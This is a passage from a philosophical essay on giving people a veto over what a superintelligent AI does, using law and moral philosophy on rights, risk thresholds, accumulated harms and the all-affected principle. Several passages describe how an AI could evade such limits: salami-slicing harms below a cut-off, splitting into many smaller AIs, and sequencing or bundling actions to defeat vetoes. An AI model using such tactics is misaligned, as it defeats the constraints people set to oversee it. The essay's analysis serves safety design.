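Calabresi and Melamed explain the attraction of liability rules with an imaginary tract of land called Guidacres. It has 1,000 owners, each with a parcel they value at $8,000. A neighbouring town of 100,000 people wants the land for a park, and each of them would pay $100 on average. The park is worth $10 million to the town and costs the owners $8 million, so a deal could leave everyone better off. But each owner has a reason to overstate their parcel's value to try to get more of the extra $2 million, and if enough of them do, there is no park. If every owner has a veto, one refusal can block the park. If each owner independently has a 0.1% chance of refusing, the chance that all 1,000 agree is about 37%.

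A public body could avoid all this by valuing the land and paying each owner. But an owner who asks for $12,000 may really value his land that highly, because he is sentimentally attached to it. Calabresi and Melamed accept that people will sometimes be paid too little under a public valuation. They think society often puts up with this because bargaining would cost more. For example, if people had a property right not to suffer accidents, every driver would have to negotiate in advance with everyone they might hit and buy the right to injure them.

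A liability rule would deal with Sobel's Howard Hughes, because a court could value his itch at a few cents and ignore his protests. But it would also remove the self-regarding veto, because people would be entitled only to money for effects in their protected domains. A surgeon could operate on the man who refused surgery, then compensate him. If the AI did the valuing, it would decide how much it owed for its own trespasses.

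The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nozick's fourth chapter, on risk and compensation, as treating rights as claims protected only by liability rules. He could still forbid killing, because nobody can compensate a dead person, and he thought similar difficulties would give most rights the force of a property rule. But a right to compensation for losses gives people no complaint about an interference that leaves them better off. That is a large gap if the aim is to restrain a benevolent superintelligence, which would be trying to make people better off. In his seventh chapter, on distributive justice, Nozick returned to property rules and held that taking the fruits of people's labour without their consent is wrong, and he did not suggest that payment would make it right.

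Designers could also mix the rules, as the law already does. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of a house that a private buyer can get only with the owner's consent, that the government may take for a price, and that the owner can't sell while drunk. People might likewise have a veto over surgery but only a right to payment for dust. This seems sensible, and it would let the cooling plan go ahead. But the farmers would have no veto over it, and they might not even have a claim to payment for their harvests, since only the dust crossed their boundary.

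### Fewer rights or weaker ones

Other defenders of self-ownership have tried to keep the right to refuse but limit what it covers. Michael Otsuka, an egalitarian, proposes that people have a very strong right not to be intentionally used as a means by being forced to give up life, limb or labour. He adds a right to whatever income they can earn with their own minds and bodies. Pollution is a side effect, so it would rarely violate either right.

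Sobel objects that Otsuka's view gives people too little protection. If your neighbour blows up his house to build a new one, knowing that the blast will injure you, he isn't using you as a means, so the view doesn't protect you. If vetoes were based on Otsuka's view, no one could veto the cooling plan because of its dust, but the AI could also release something poisonous, as long as the poisoning wasn't part of its plan. Sobel also doubts that the view would protect freedom of speech or sexual freedom, as Otsuka wants, because it isn't clear that someone who forbids an opinion is using the speaker.

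Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Otsuka have suggested a different set of limits. They start from full self-ownership, roughly the strongest set of rights over oneself that is compatible with everyone else having the same. They recognise that this leads to strange results. If you put out a dangerous fire and accidentally send a chip of stone a hundred yards, and it lightly flicks somebody's hand, you violate that person's rights. They therefore allow four possible exceptions, for boundary crossings that are very unlikely, do only trivial harm, were not reasonably foreseeable, or bring enormous benefits to others. People who accept self-ownership can adopt any combination of these, which gives 16 versions of the view.

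Sobel finds the list ad hoc and thinks none of the exceptions works on its own. We blame people less for harms they couldn't foresee, but the victim may still defend herself, which suggests her rights are at stake. An exception for trivial harms would also excuse stealing a pin. An exception for enormous benefits doesn't cover an ordinary drive to work, although all the drives together make many people itch. A superintelligence could rarely use the exception for unforeseeable harms, because it would foresee so many. It would benefit far more from the exception for enormous benefits, which could cover most of its large projects.

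Sobel prefers graded protection, in which the more serious a crossing is, the more good it must do to be permissible. As an illustration, he suggests that a crossing with N units of harm might have to produce at least 20N units of good. You could then borrow someone's tennis racket without asking to save a life, and industry could make people itch if it did enough good. But nobody could harm you just because others would gain slightly more than you lost.

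Suppose the dust from the cooling plan does about one cent's worth of harm to each of 8 billion people, or $80 million in all. The plan would then have to do at least $1.6 billion of good, which it probably would. Now suppose the change in rainfall also costs 100 million farmers $500 each, or $50 billion in all. If moving the rain crosses their boundaries, the plan would have to do $1 trillion of good to justify their losses alone. If it doesn't, their losses only reduce the plan's total benefit by $50 billion. Even with graded protection, much depends on where the boundaries are.

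The number 20 also conflicts with two common moral judgments. Most people think that you may turn a runaway tram away from five people and towards one, but the rule forbids it because five lives are fewer than 20 times one life. Most people also think that you may not take someone's kidney to save a life, but the rule allows it if losing a kidney is less than a twentieth as bad as dying. Sobel admits that no single multiplier gives the expected answer in both cases, and suggests that intended harms might need a higher one.

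Someone also has to decide how serious each crossing is. Sobel, in *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, argues that an objective measure doesn't fit self-ownership. Joe owns both his hair and his hat, so if he would rather lose his hair, it would be odd to take the hat because an expert ranks hair higher. But if seriousness depends on how much people mind, those who care little about their freedom of religion would have only weak protection for it. On either measure, it would often be permissible to tax rich people who would barely notice in order to help people in desperate need. Sobel doesn't object to that, but many defenders of self-ownership do.

 

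Graded protection increases in proportion to the harm, which a veto can't do. But it doesn't let anyone block an action, because enough benefit to others always overrides it. An AI whose projects help billions of people could nearly always do 20 times as much good as the harm it did to one person.

### Do other theories of rights have the same problem?

Freiman, in *Trivial Rights Infringements*, argues that the objection applies to other theories besides libertarianism, including that of the liberal philosopher John Rawls. Rawls holds that nobody may infringe basic liberties except for the sake of other basic liberties, and he counts bodily integrity and personal property among them. But when you pull out of your driveway, a few particles from your car settle in your neighbour's lungs, and when you take a wrong turn, you might use a stranger's drive to turn round. Freiman thinks these things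 are permissible because they do almost no harm and some good, and he takes this as a reason to move towards utilitarianism.

His argument shows a problem only for theories in which ordinary benefits can never outweigh a right. Graded protection avoids the problem, but a self-regarding veto doesn't, because no benefit can outweigh a veto. Any version of the veto that protects people's bodies will therefore need a rule for dust.

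### How absolute are the boundaries?

Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, distinguishes three conceptions of natural rights. If rights are absolute, crossing a boundary without clear-headed and informed consent is always wrong. Bounded absolute rights allow exceptions when consent is impossible, a moral catastrophe is imminent, or the crossing prevents another crossing. Restricted rights allow further exceptions. Warren argues that Nozick held the restricted conception, because he let people cross boundaries to reduce certain risks if they offered compensation. This reading is narrower than Sobel's, since Warren denies that Nozick let compensation excuse crossings in general.

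An absolute conception gives everyone a veto over the cooling plan. The bounded conception might not help much, because the AI could ask people for their consent and a disaster that unfolds over decades may not count as imminent. The best argument for an exception is that the people who burned the coal are crossing the coastal farmer's boundary by flooding his fields, and the AI would be preventing this. Warren is sceptical about allowing boundary crossings that prevent other crossings. If the designers did allow them, the AI could justify a great many, because there is always some wrong it could prevent.

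Nozick needed the restricted conception to justify a minimal state. He imagined a dominant protection agency that stops outsiders from enforcing their own rights in ways it considers risky, and compensates them by offering its protection, sometimes at a reduced price. Warren points out that the offer seems to count as compensation even if the outsiders turn it down. Warren also quotes the anarchist Roy Childs, who joked that Nozick would compensate people for the loss of their freedom by giving them "nothing less than the State". A superintelligence could likewise disarm people and offer them its protection as compensation.

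Critics on the left and the right thought that Nozick had abandoned his own starting point. The legal theorist Randy Barnett wrote that compensation doesn't make aggression permissible in the way that paying an agreed price makes an exchange permissible. Robert Paul Wolff, a left-wing anarchist, thought that Nozick, to be consistent, had to forbid all boundary crossings without consent, and that this would leave everyone afraid to do anything. Warren sides with those who keep rights absolute, at least within limits, and concludes that natural-rights theorists should doubt whether any state is justified.

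He also thinks exceptions are hard to contain once a theory allows them, and that rights then become one more item in a cost-benefit analysis. In 1989 Nozick wrote that we needn't decide whether there is a right to discriminate that other considerations override, or no such right. Warren takes this as an admission that rights no longer matter if many things can override them. That seems too strong, since a right that only a twentyfold benefit can override still forbids many actions. But somebody has to estimate the benefit, and if the AI does, the man who refused surgery is protected only if the AI judges the benefit too small to override his right.

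## How large an effect must be: thresholds, risk and accumulation

The simplest rule for dust is to ignore it. Under a cut-off, the AI needs permission only from people who stand to lose more than a certain amount. Suppose action a could have several outcomes, where outcome k has probability p_k and would cost person i a loss of ℓ_ik compared with the baseline. Then i may veto a if and only if

L_i(a) = Σ p_k × ℓ_ik > t,

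where L_i(a) is i's expected loss and t is the cut-off. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 0.5, so it gives nobody a veto if t is 1. The sum counts only losses, so Ana's quicker journey to work doesn't cancel her lost sleep.

This rule removes vetoes based on a yearly itch, an extra day's wait for a hospital bed or a fraction of a cent on the price of steel. The baker and the farmers keep theirs because they lose a lot. A hundred million farmers could therefore still block the cooling plan, but everyone else could no longer block it over a few specks of dust.

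Somebody has to choose t and its units. If people chose their own cut-offs, anyone could choose zero, and if the AI chose, it could raise t until nobody had a veto. So the designers would probably have to fix t in advance, rather than case by case as a court might. Money is a convenient unit, but losing $500 ruins one farmer and barely troubles another. The chance of dying is comparable between rich and poor, but it doesn't measure what Ana loses if the AI reads her letters. It does at least have customary thresholds. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, reports that the most common proposals treat a lethal risk as of little concern below 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. He adds that these are only the levels people seem to accept, which doesn't make them acceptable. A risk of 1 in 1,000,000 imposed on everyone alive would kill about 8,000 people, none of whom would have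 had a veto.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose that t is 1, in whatever unit the designers have chosen.

| What the AI does | Total loss | Who has a veto? |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand actions that each cost Ana 0.9 | 900 | Nobody |
| One action that costs each of 8 billion people 0.9 | 7.2 billion | Nobody |
| One action that costs Ana 1.1 and gives everyone else 100 | 1.1 | Ana |

An AI could exploit the first row on purpose. If Ana could veto its taking a metre of her garden, it could take a centimetre a day for a hundred days instead. Even a well-meaning AI might do thousands of useful things that each harm Ana slightly, and she could end up much worse off without ever having had a chance to object.

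A defender of the veto might accept the third row. The veto is supposed to keep other people's gains from determining what happens to Ana, and if her loss of 1.1 were an operation she didn't want, most of us would take her side. The second and third rows are harder to accept together. They imply that Ana's loss of 1.1 can block gains of almost 800 billion, while losses of 7.2 billion give no one a veto because they are evenly spread.

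Nozick noticed a similar problem with pollution. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagines a polluter who costs every person in the United States twenty cents. The total came to about $40 million in 1974, but no single victim would have gained by suing. He suggested letting lawyers sue on behalf of the public and keep any damages people didn't claim. This could make the polluter pay, but it would not give anyone a veto.

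### The Harmless Torturers

The best-known discussion of effects that are unnoticeable singly but serious together is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In what he calls the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and no single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks these Harmless Torturers act just as wrongly as they used to. If each turn harms a victim by 0.9 units and the threshold for a veto is 1, the victims can't veto any of the turns.

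One might object that a change nobody can notice isn't a loss at all. Parfit answers with a case in which a thousand wounded men lie thirsty in the desert, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will share it equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Once the men have a tenth of a pint each, they can't notice the next thousandth. Now suppose that:

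- (A) a pain can't become better or worse by an amount too small to notice, and
- (B) if a pain is at least as bad in a second outcome as in a first, and at least as bad in a third as in the second, it is at least as bad in the third as in the first.

(A) implies that each extra pint leaves every man's thirst at least as bad as it was. (B) then implies that a man who drinks a whole pint is as thirsty as one who drinks a tenth of a pint. That is absurd, so either (A) or (B) is false, and Parfit rejects (A). He thinks a pain is worse if the person minds it more, and that people can mind something slightly more without being able to tell.

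This matters if the AI adds up people's losses. If (A) is true, each turn of the switch causes the victim no loss, so the total after a thousand turns is still zero. A running total can protect the victims only if it includes losses they can't feel.

Parfit also offers an explanation that doesn't depend on rejecting (A), which is that each torturer belongs to a group that together causes great suffering. He prefers this explanation because of a case in which only one torturer comes to work one morning and presses the button once, when the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. Parfit is inclined to think this torturer acts wrongly, but he knows many people who disagree, and the group explanation still lets them condemn the torturers when all of them turn up.

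Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agrees that people shouldn't ignore such effects but doubts that Parfit's account works outside his examples. Most real cases involve painless exposure to chemicals or radiation, and nobody knows who else has contributed, so a polluter can always say that the other exposures needed to cause harm never happened. She reports that about 400,000 American servicemen were exposed to fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962. Thousands of them or their survivors blamed the fallout for injuries and deaths, but she says courts had awarded benefits to only ten men. She would rather ask how much each act adds to people's risk, which doesn't require tracing a particular cancer to a particular cause.

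This problem is easier with a single AI. One agent replaces the thousand torturers, so it causes all of each victim's pain, as in the Bad Old Days, and can't plead ignorance of its other actions. But it might be able to split itself up. *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* (Rabinowitz 1978) raises a similar problem for Nozick. A man owns several factories that together frighten the neighbours. They tell him to reduce the danger or close, so he sells each factory to a different person. The total danger is unchanged, but no single factory is risky enough to forbid. An AI could likewise hand its projects to a thousand smaller AIs, each allowed effects up to its own cut-off.

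### Keeping a running total

One amendment is to keep a running total of each person's losses. Ana gets a veto once her past losses plus her expected loss from the next action exceed some larger limit, T. If T is 100 and she loses 0.9 from each action, the AI can take 111 actions and she can veto the 112th.

After that, she can veto anything that would do her more harm than the little room left in her account allows. If dust, noise and delays from the AI's everyday work do her 0.01 of harm a day, her account will be full after about 27 years, as will the accounts of most people her age. The amendment would then have postponed the unanimity rule by a generation. The designers could reset everyone's account each January, but then the AI could do Ana 100 of harm every year for the rest of her life.

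They could also let benefits reduce the total. Ana's total might then never reach the threshold, because a superintelligence would probably do her far more good than harm. But it could then offset taking her garden by curing her arthritis. This is close to Nozick's "cross and compensate", except that here the AI compensates her first.

Nozick observes that when many small risks add up to a frightening total, banning them all would be needlessly strict, since some could go ahead without ill effect. A society might allow trains and forbid Russian roulette, even if the two are equally dangerous to a passer-by, because trains are more useful. A running total can't make this distinction, because it stops whatever comes last, even if that is a flood barrier. The AI could exploit this by taking the least popular actions first, while everyone's total is still below the limit, and leaving the flood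 barrier until the end, when few people would want to veto it.

### Judging whole policies

The other amendment is to let people veto policies instead of single actions. The thousand actions that harm Ana by 0.9 each then count as one policy that harms her by 900, and she can block it before it starts. For a series of similar actions, such as taking her garden a centimetre at a time, this works much better than a running total.

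But somebody has to decide where one policy ends and the next begins. Hansson points out that workers may get a different level of protection from radiation depending on whether officials group it with other radiation hazards or with other hazards at work. If the AI decides, it can divide a policy until each part falls below t. If the designers insist on large policies, people have to accept or refuse a lot at once, and the AI can attach something they hate to something they need. The largest possible policy is everything the AI will ever do. Nearly everyone would lose more than 1 from that over a lifetime, so nearly everyone could veto it.

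Neither amendment helps with the action that makes 8 billion people lose 0.9 each, because no one ever loses more than that. To catch it, the rule would have to add up losses across people, and the total wouldn't be any one person's loss. Rabinowitz argues that the danger people create together is a problem for everyone in an area, to be solved by public rules on the total, and that the rule-makers should be chosen by democratic principles. Such rules may well be the right answer to widely spread losses, but they don't give each person a veto.

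### How small a risk gives someone a veto?

So far, this section has treated losses as certain. Most large projects also carry a small chance of something terrible, which Nozick thought was a serious problem for natural rights. In his tradition, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, so there is no lower limit for certain harms. But there seems to need to be one for possible harms, because almost everything people do puts someone at slight risk. Nozick considered a cut-off for expected harm but could not see what would set its level. The obvious choice is the expected harm of the least serious rights violation, which is stealing the pin. If a pin is worth a cent and a life is worth $10 million, then a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone, which is roughly the risk to your neighbour when you make toast, does as much expected harm as stealing a pin.

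McKerlie (1986), in *Rights and Risk*, thinks that this particular argument can be answered, but that theories of rights still can't handle risk because of their basic nature. Hansson similarly argues that a theory that protects each person uncompromisingly provides no basis for deciding which probabilities are negligible, so the limit has to come from somewhere else. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, tries to work out which risks are morally acceptable given people's rights, and says that earlier attempts never got beyond sketches. The designers of a veto aren't bound by Nozick's principles, so they could borrow a limit from custom, but a borrowed limit still gives strange results.

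Hansson describes a gas leak at a chemical factory. A repairman can stop it, but he would have a 90% chance of dying. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. If people may veto any risk of death above 1 in 100, the repairman can refuse and the neighbours can't, so the AI releases the gas and about ten people die. That might be defensible, since Hansson thinks a rational person could decline to send the repairman. But if the cut-off is 1 in 10,000, the neighbours can veto too, and the AI might be unable to do anything about the leak.

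Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, discusses a case from the philosopher David McCarthy that is harder to defend. You can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming your one neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the cut-off lies between those two risks, only dumping in the pond violates anyone's rights. Yet dumping in the river is much more dangerous, because it has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person.

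McCarthy concludes that every risk, however small, infringes a right, but that a good enough reason can justify the infringement. Smith objects that rights carry very little weight if wanting a slice of toast can outweigh them. The designers of a veto couldn't use McCarthy's answer, because a veto holds however good the reason for overriding it.

Smith's own proposal is that a risk is high if the harm would be a normal result of the action, however improbable it is. Suppose someone puts one bullet in one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires it at you. Your chance of dying is 1 in 600,000, which is below many cut-offs, but you would surely be entitled to stop him. Smith thinks this is because your death would need no special explanation, since the bullet had to be somewhere. If your neighbour killed you by making toast, that would need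 a special explanation, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak.

Smith's test would also stop an AI from hiding a danger by spreading it out. If it would be normal for somebody downstream to come to harm, it must be normal for at least one particular person. If everyone is in the same position, it is normal for each of them, so they would all have a veto. But a project affecting billions of people may well harm somebody in an unremarkable way. If the AI's best vaccine killed one person in a million at random, and those deaths needed no further explanation, anyone offered the vaccine could stop the whole programme. Smith's test explains why Russian roulette is wrong better than a cut-off does, but as a rule for vetoes it could allow almost as many as having no cut-off.

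### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson rejects vetoes over risk. If everyone had one, you could stop me from driving in your town, I could stop you from heating your house with coal, and we would have "a society of stalemates". He looks for a rule that still respects each person, and gets there by revising a series of simpler ones:

1. A risk to someone is acceptable if it brings a greater benefit to anybody. This allows some people to be exploited for the sake of others.
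2. The benefit must go to the person at risk. This would ban nearly all traffic, because a stranger's car journey is of no use to you.
3. People may also impose the same risk on one another if the arrangement benefits each of them. We can then all drive. But a factory that makes something you don't use still can't put you at risk, even if its customers live beside a factory that makes something you do use.
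4. The risk must be part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. This permits both factories. It also permits a society where a protected upper class gets most of the benefits and the workers who face the dangers are barely better off than they would be outside it.
5. The system must also be equitable, so that everyone gets a fair share of the advantages.

Hansson offers the fifth rule as a preliminary proposal. Applied to an AI, it would cover everything the AI does and require that Ana gain on balance and get a fair share. It would count the 900 that she lost in small amounts, but it would probably not let her block an action that made her lose 1.1 if she gained much more from the rest of the system.

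Nozick criticised a similar idea from the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who thought people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death because each gets to pursue his own ends in return. Nozick replied that children who die from these risks never get the benefit, and that it doesn't help them that every adult once faced the same dangers. He thought it would be fairer to pay people for each risk they faced, but that working out the payments would cost an enormous amount. A superintelligence might be able to work them out for much less.

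Adults can be left out too. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, of a book on risk by John Oberdiek notes that some people are pedestrians and never drivers, so they bear more of the danger of traffic and impose less of it. Hansson's fourth rule can include them if they benefit in other ways, such as from deliveries. It can also include an AI that faces no danger from the trains it runs, because the rule requires only that the people at risk benefit from the system.

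A system can also be fair when judged by people's prospects beforehand and still treat its victims badly. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that contractualists who judge risky practices this way can't explain why victims should prefer compensation for the harm they suffer to a small payment for having been at risk. Hansson's rule seems open to the same complaint. If the railway kills Dave, his family will find little comfort in knowing that the system's expected benefits to him outweighed its risks.

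The biggest difficulty for a veto is that a benevolent superintelligence could easily pass Hansson's test. If it gave everyone longer lives and free goods, and shared them fairly, the Ugandan farmer would have no complaint about her lost harvest, because she would still be better off overall. Hansson wrote his rule for risks. Extending it to deliberate intrusions would be a mistake, since the AI could then operate on the man who refused surgery as long as it had been generous to him in other ways. Even for risks, someone has to judge whether the system is equitable, and Ana can't stop it just by refusing.

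### Whose probabilities?

The formula needs a probability for each outcome, and Ana and the AI may disagree about it. If her own estimate counts, anyone who believes, or pretends to believe, that the cooling plan will poison them has a veto. Among 8 billion people there would be many such people, so the cut-off would hardly reduce the number of vetoes.

The AI's estimates would nearly always be better, but using them lets the AI decide who may stop it. It could also be wrong without anyone finding out. Hansson explains that studies of disease can reliably detect only relative increases in risk of about 10% or more. For heart disease, which has a lifetime risk of around 10%, that means one extra death per 100 people. An action that raised everyone's risk by slightly less could kill nearly 80 million of the people now alive without being reliably detected by ordinary studies. The limits people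 usually accept are between 100 and 10,000 times lower than what those studies can detect, so people would often have to trust the AI's claim that it had respected them.

Smith suggests that the probability that matters is the one the evidence supports, which may differ from what anybody believes. This sensible standard would allow outside experts to check the AI's reasoning. But evidence often supports only a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that probabilities are very rarely known for certain outside textbook cases such as fair dice. Suppose Ana's chance of losing 500 is somewhere between 0.1% and 0.4%. Her expected loss is then between 0.5 and 2, so with t at 1 she may or may not have a veto. Using the top of the range would be safer, and it would give the AI a reason to gather better evidence, which would narrow the range. But it would also give a great many people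 a veto over anything new, including the cooling plan, because the range would be wide.

### People who are unusually easy to hurt

The formula also needs a measure of loss. The designers could use the effect on an average person, the effect on the particular person's health, or how much that person minds. The table uses invented numbers for four people who breathe the same dust from the cooling plan, and t is again 1.

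| Person | Loss to an average person | Damage to this person's health | How much this person minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in good health | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Someone with severe asthma | 0.1 | **40** | **40** |
| Someone healthy who is terrified of contamination | 0.1 | 0.1 | **40** |
| Someone with severe asthma who is used to hardship | 0.1 | **40** | 0.5 |

A figure in bold means that the person has a veto. A rule meant to protect individuals shouldn't use averages, even though they are easy to work with, because they would let the AI put a person with asthma in hospital on the grounds that most people would only cough.

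A common scale of damage to health protects people with asthma and excludes people who are only frightened. It would work well for injuries but badly for things that matter because of what they mean to someone. If a railway runs over a family's graves, nobody's health suffers and the land may be worth little, but the family might rather lose their house.

Measuring an effect by how much people mind it would protect the graves, and it fits Parfit's view that a pain is worse if the person minds it more. But it would also give a veto to someone who is terrified of a harmless speck, and take one away from people whose hard lives have taught them to expect little and complain less. People's claims about how much they mind would also be hard to check, although a superintelligence might be able to tell.

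Giving people a veto if either measure exceeds t would include everyone who has a serious complaint, but also everyone who merely feels strongly. Fewer people would qualify if the rule used health alone for physical effects, and people's own valuations only for a short list of things such as homes and graves. The number could still be large, because if one person in 10,000 were vulnerable enough to suffer badly from the dust, 800,000 people would have a veto over the cooling plan, not counting farmers.

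## Who counts as affected: democratic theory, courts and the AI as judge

Democratic theorists have long faced the similar problem of who should take part in a decision. Many accept the all-affected principle, the claim that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, introduce it with a story much like the cooling plan. In Neal Stephenson's 2021 novel *Termination Shock*, a billionaire in Texas builds an enormous gun and fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some places get milder weather and others get worse storms. Nobody in Texas stops him, and people in the harmed countries have no vote there, so some governments send spies and one sends soldiers. Under the all-affected principle, everyone in the world should have a say in what he does.

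Having a say is much weaker than having a veto. Fung and Gray count voting, speaking at a council meeting and joining a protest as ways of having a say. They even count a rule that makes officials consider how a decision will affect you. You can have all of these and the decision can still go against you. The principle began as something closer to a veto. Justinian's code of Roman law contained the maxim "What touches all similarly must be approved by all", which sounds like the unanimity rule. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl, whom many credit with the modern version, asked only that people affected by a government's decisions have a right to participate in that government.

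### Everyone who might be affected

Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the all-affected principle, if we take it seriously, includes nearly everyone in nearly every decision. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, sets out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose a council can pay for a road, which would change only Ana's life, or a clinic, which would change only Ben's.
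2. If only people whose lives the decision actually changes may take part, Ana should decide if the council is going to choose the road, and Ben if it is going to choose the clinic. So nobody can tell who should take part until the decision is over.
3. Both of them have something at stake whatever the council chooses. The principle should therefore include everyone whom any of the options could affect.
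4. The council could spend the same money, or an hour of its time, on almost anything, including help for somebody on another continent.
5. So almost everyone has a possible interest in almost every decision, and should take part in it.

Goodin accepted this conclusion. He thought people all over the world would ideally vote on almost every decision, though he knew this was impractical and suggested looking for the nearest workable arrangement. Lagerspetz replied that people liked the principle because they hoped it would tell them where to draw boundaries, and Goodin's ideal has none. The ideal also doesn't show which compromise is best. If the whole world can't vote on something, a national vote isn't necessarily better than a local one, because the reasons against a global vote may also apply to a national one.

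Applied to vetoes, Goodin's argument would bring back the unanimity rule more directly than the argument about traffic and conceptions does. Ines would count as affected by Ana's railway even if it didn't change her life at all, because the AI could have spent the same day working on a cure for her.

In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius thinks Goodin's argument goes wrong when it moves from the options people actually face to every option they might have faced. Suppose that under one policy group X gains 10 and group Y loses 10, while under the other X gains 5 and nothing happens to Y. Arrhenius would give Y a say because Y has 10 at stake whichever policy wins, but would not give one to people who would have had something at stake only if there had been a third policy. Arrhenius would also let people's influence depend on how likely the decision is to matter to them,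 which would leave most people with almost no influence over most decisions.

A veto can't shrink in this way, but the do-nothing baseline already solves the problem in step 2. The AI compares each action only with doing nothing, so it can work out whom the action affects without knowing what it will eventually choose. In the example, Y can veto the first policy but not the second. The drawback is that people can't object to the AI's failure to propose an option. Ines, for instance, can't object to the railway by arguing that the AI should have been looking for her cure.

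Goodin also argued that including too many people does no harm. Suppose a decision matters to 1,000 people but not to another million, and all of them vote. The million have no reason to prefer either side, he reasoned, so they will split about evenly and the 1,000 will settle the result. But a million random votes typically leave one side ahead by about 800, so even if the 1,000 all voted the same way, they would lose about 16% of the time. Lagerspetz also objects that people with nothing at stake often vote anyway, out of prejudice, by mistake, or because they dislike how others live, so the million could outvote the 1,000 on a decision that matters only to the 1,000.

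Including too many people is far more damaging when they have vetoes instead of votes. Random votes mostly cancel out, but vetoes don't, so a single objector among the million could stop the proposal.

### The rejected suitors

Some people have a great deal at stake in a decision but no claim to take part in it. In Nozick's example, four men propose to a woman. Her choice will deeply affect all four, and anyone else who hoped to marry one of them, but nobody would suggest that she and the four men vote on it. Giving the men vetoes would be even worse, since each could forbid her to marry any of the others. The self-regarding veto restrains only the AI, so the suitors could not use it against her directly. But if the AI registered marriages, or introduced her to a fifth man, each of the four could say that this affected him.

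Arrhenius doesn't think the example refutes the all-affected principle, because the principle leaves open which effects count and what kind of influence they justify. He would give the woman a veto over something as vital as whom she marries, while the suitors could still send her flowers and poems. That is the right answer, but it doesn't follow from how much each person stands to lose, since one suitor might be heartbroken for life while she finds it hard to choose between two of the others.

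A better explanation may be that the suitors want something only the woman can give, and she is free to refuse. The baker is much like the suitors, because she needs her customers to choose her bread. The farmers' case is different because their rain never depended on anyone's consent. So the example supports giving a veto to the farmers but not to the baker, the distinction that the word "security" couldn't provide.

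Another of Nozick's examples is less clear. Thidwick, a moose from a children's book by Dr Seuss, has other animals living in his antlers. Nozick asks whether Thidwick must stay on the side of the lake where food is scarcer if the animals vote against crossing. He expects us to say no. But Arrhenius thinks that if the animals could reason as we do, and their lives depended on staying while Thidwick only wanted better food, they should perhaps have a veto. People who had come to rely on an AI for food and electricity would be in a similar position. Under the do-nothing baseline, though, they couldn't object if the AI stopped supplying these.

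Carens (2024), in *Membership within and beyond Borders*, agrees with Nozick that the woman should choose, but points out that other people had already restricted her choice. When Nozick's book came out in 1974, she could not have married another woman, and law and custom made it hard to stay single. An AI could similarly leave everyone free to choose while controlling what they can choose from. The baker's customers may buy from anyone they like, but they can only buy the AI's bread once every other producer has closed.

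### Does one principle settle who decides?

Valentini (2024) argues in *Who Should Decide?* that no single principle can settle who should make a decision. When a university hires a lecturer, the candidates have the most at stake, but it would be absurd to let them vote on the appointment. The decision might instead belong to the whole department, a committee, or a committee with outside experts, and each arrangement could be right for some university. She thinks the answer depends on the purpose of the activity, the values behind it and what is feasible. She finds the all-affected principle more useful as advice on how to decide, since people who make decisions should usually consider those they affect. Even that has exceptions, because a hiring committee shouldn't choose a candidate based on who most needs the job.

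Her own experience suggests that stakes are not all that matters. She was an Italian living in Britain in 2016, so she could not vote in the referendum on leaving the European Union or in the American presidential election. She thought the American result would probably affect her more, but she felt more aggrieved about the referendum. One reason was that Britain could easily have let long-term residents from the EU vote, while the United States could not practicably have let the whole world vote. Another was that she had moved to Britain on the understanding that it guaranteed her rights as an EU citizen, and the referendum could change those terms without her having a vote.

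If Valentini is right, the designers of a veto should stop looking for one definition of the protected domain that suits every action. They might give people a veto over surgery because it is done to their own bodies, and give Ana a veto over the railway because she bought her house after the AI promised not to build a railway there. A neighbour who hears just as much noise but never relied on a promise might not get a veto. This approach works best for activities whose purpose people already understand, such as medicine or teaching. It helps less with the cooling plan, because nobody has an established practice of choosing the world's rainfall.

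### Votes in proportion to stakes

People could get more votes on the decisions that matter more to them, rather than a full vote or none. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, imagine three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to one person, who supports it, and very slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. With votes in proportion to stakes, all three pass, and everyone gets what matters most to them. Vetoes would block all three, since one opponent with a tiny stake is enough. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, warns that people would exaggerate their stakes to get more votes, though a superintelligence might be able to measure them. A more serious problem is that weighted votes don't protect one person from a large enough crowd. Suppose the man who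 refuses surgery has a stake of 1, and each of 8 billion other people has a stake of a billionth in his recovery. Their stakes add up to 8, so he gets a ninth of the votes on his own operation.

Goodin would keep some matters out of voting, because he thinks even a democratic majority may not intrude on people's private sphere. This suggests giving people vetoes within that sphere and votes on everything else. The man could then refuse his operation, and the brother couldn't interfere with his sister's treatment. But the farmers would only have votes on the cooling plan, and they would be outvoted if most people gained from it.

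### Being subject to a ruler

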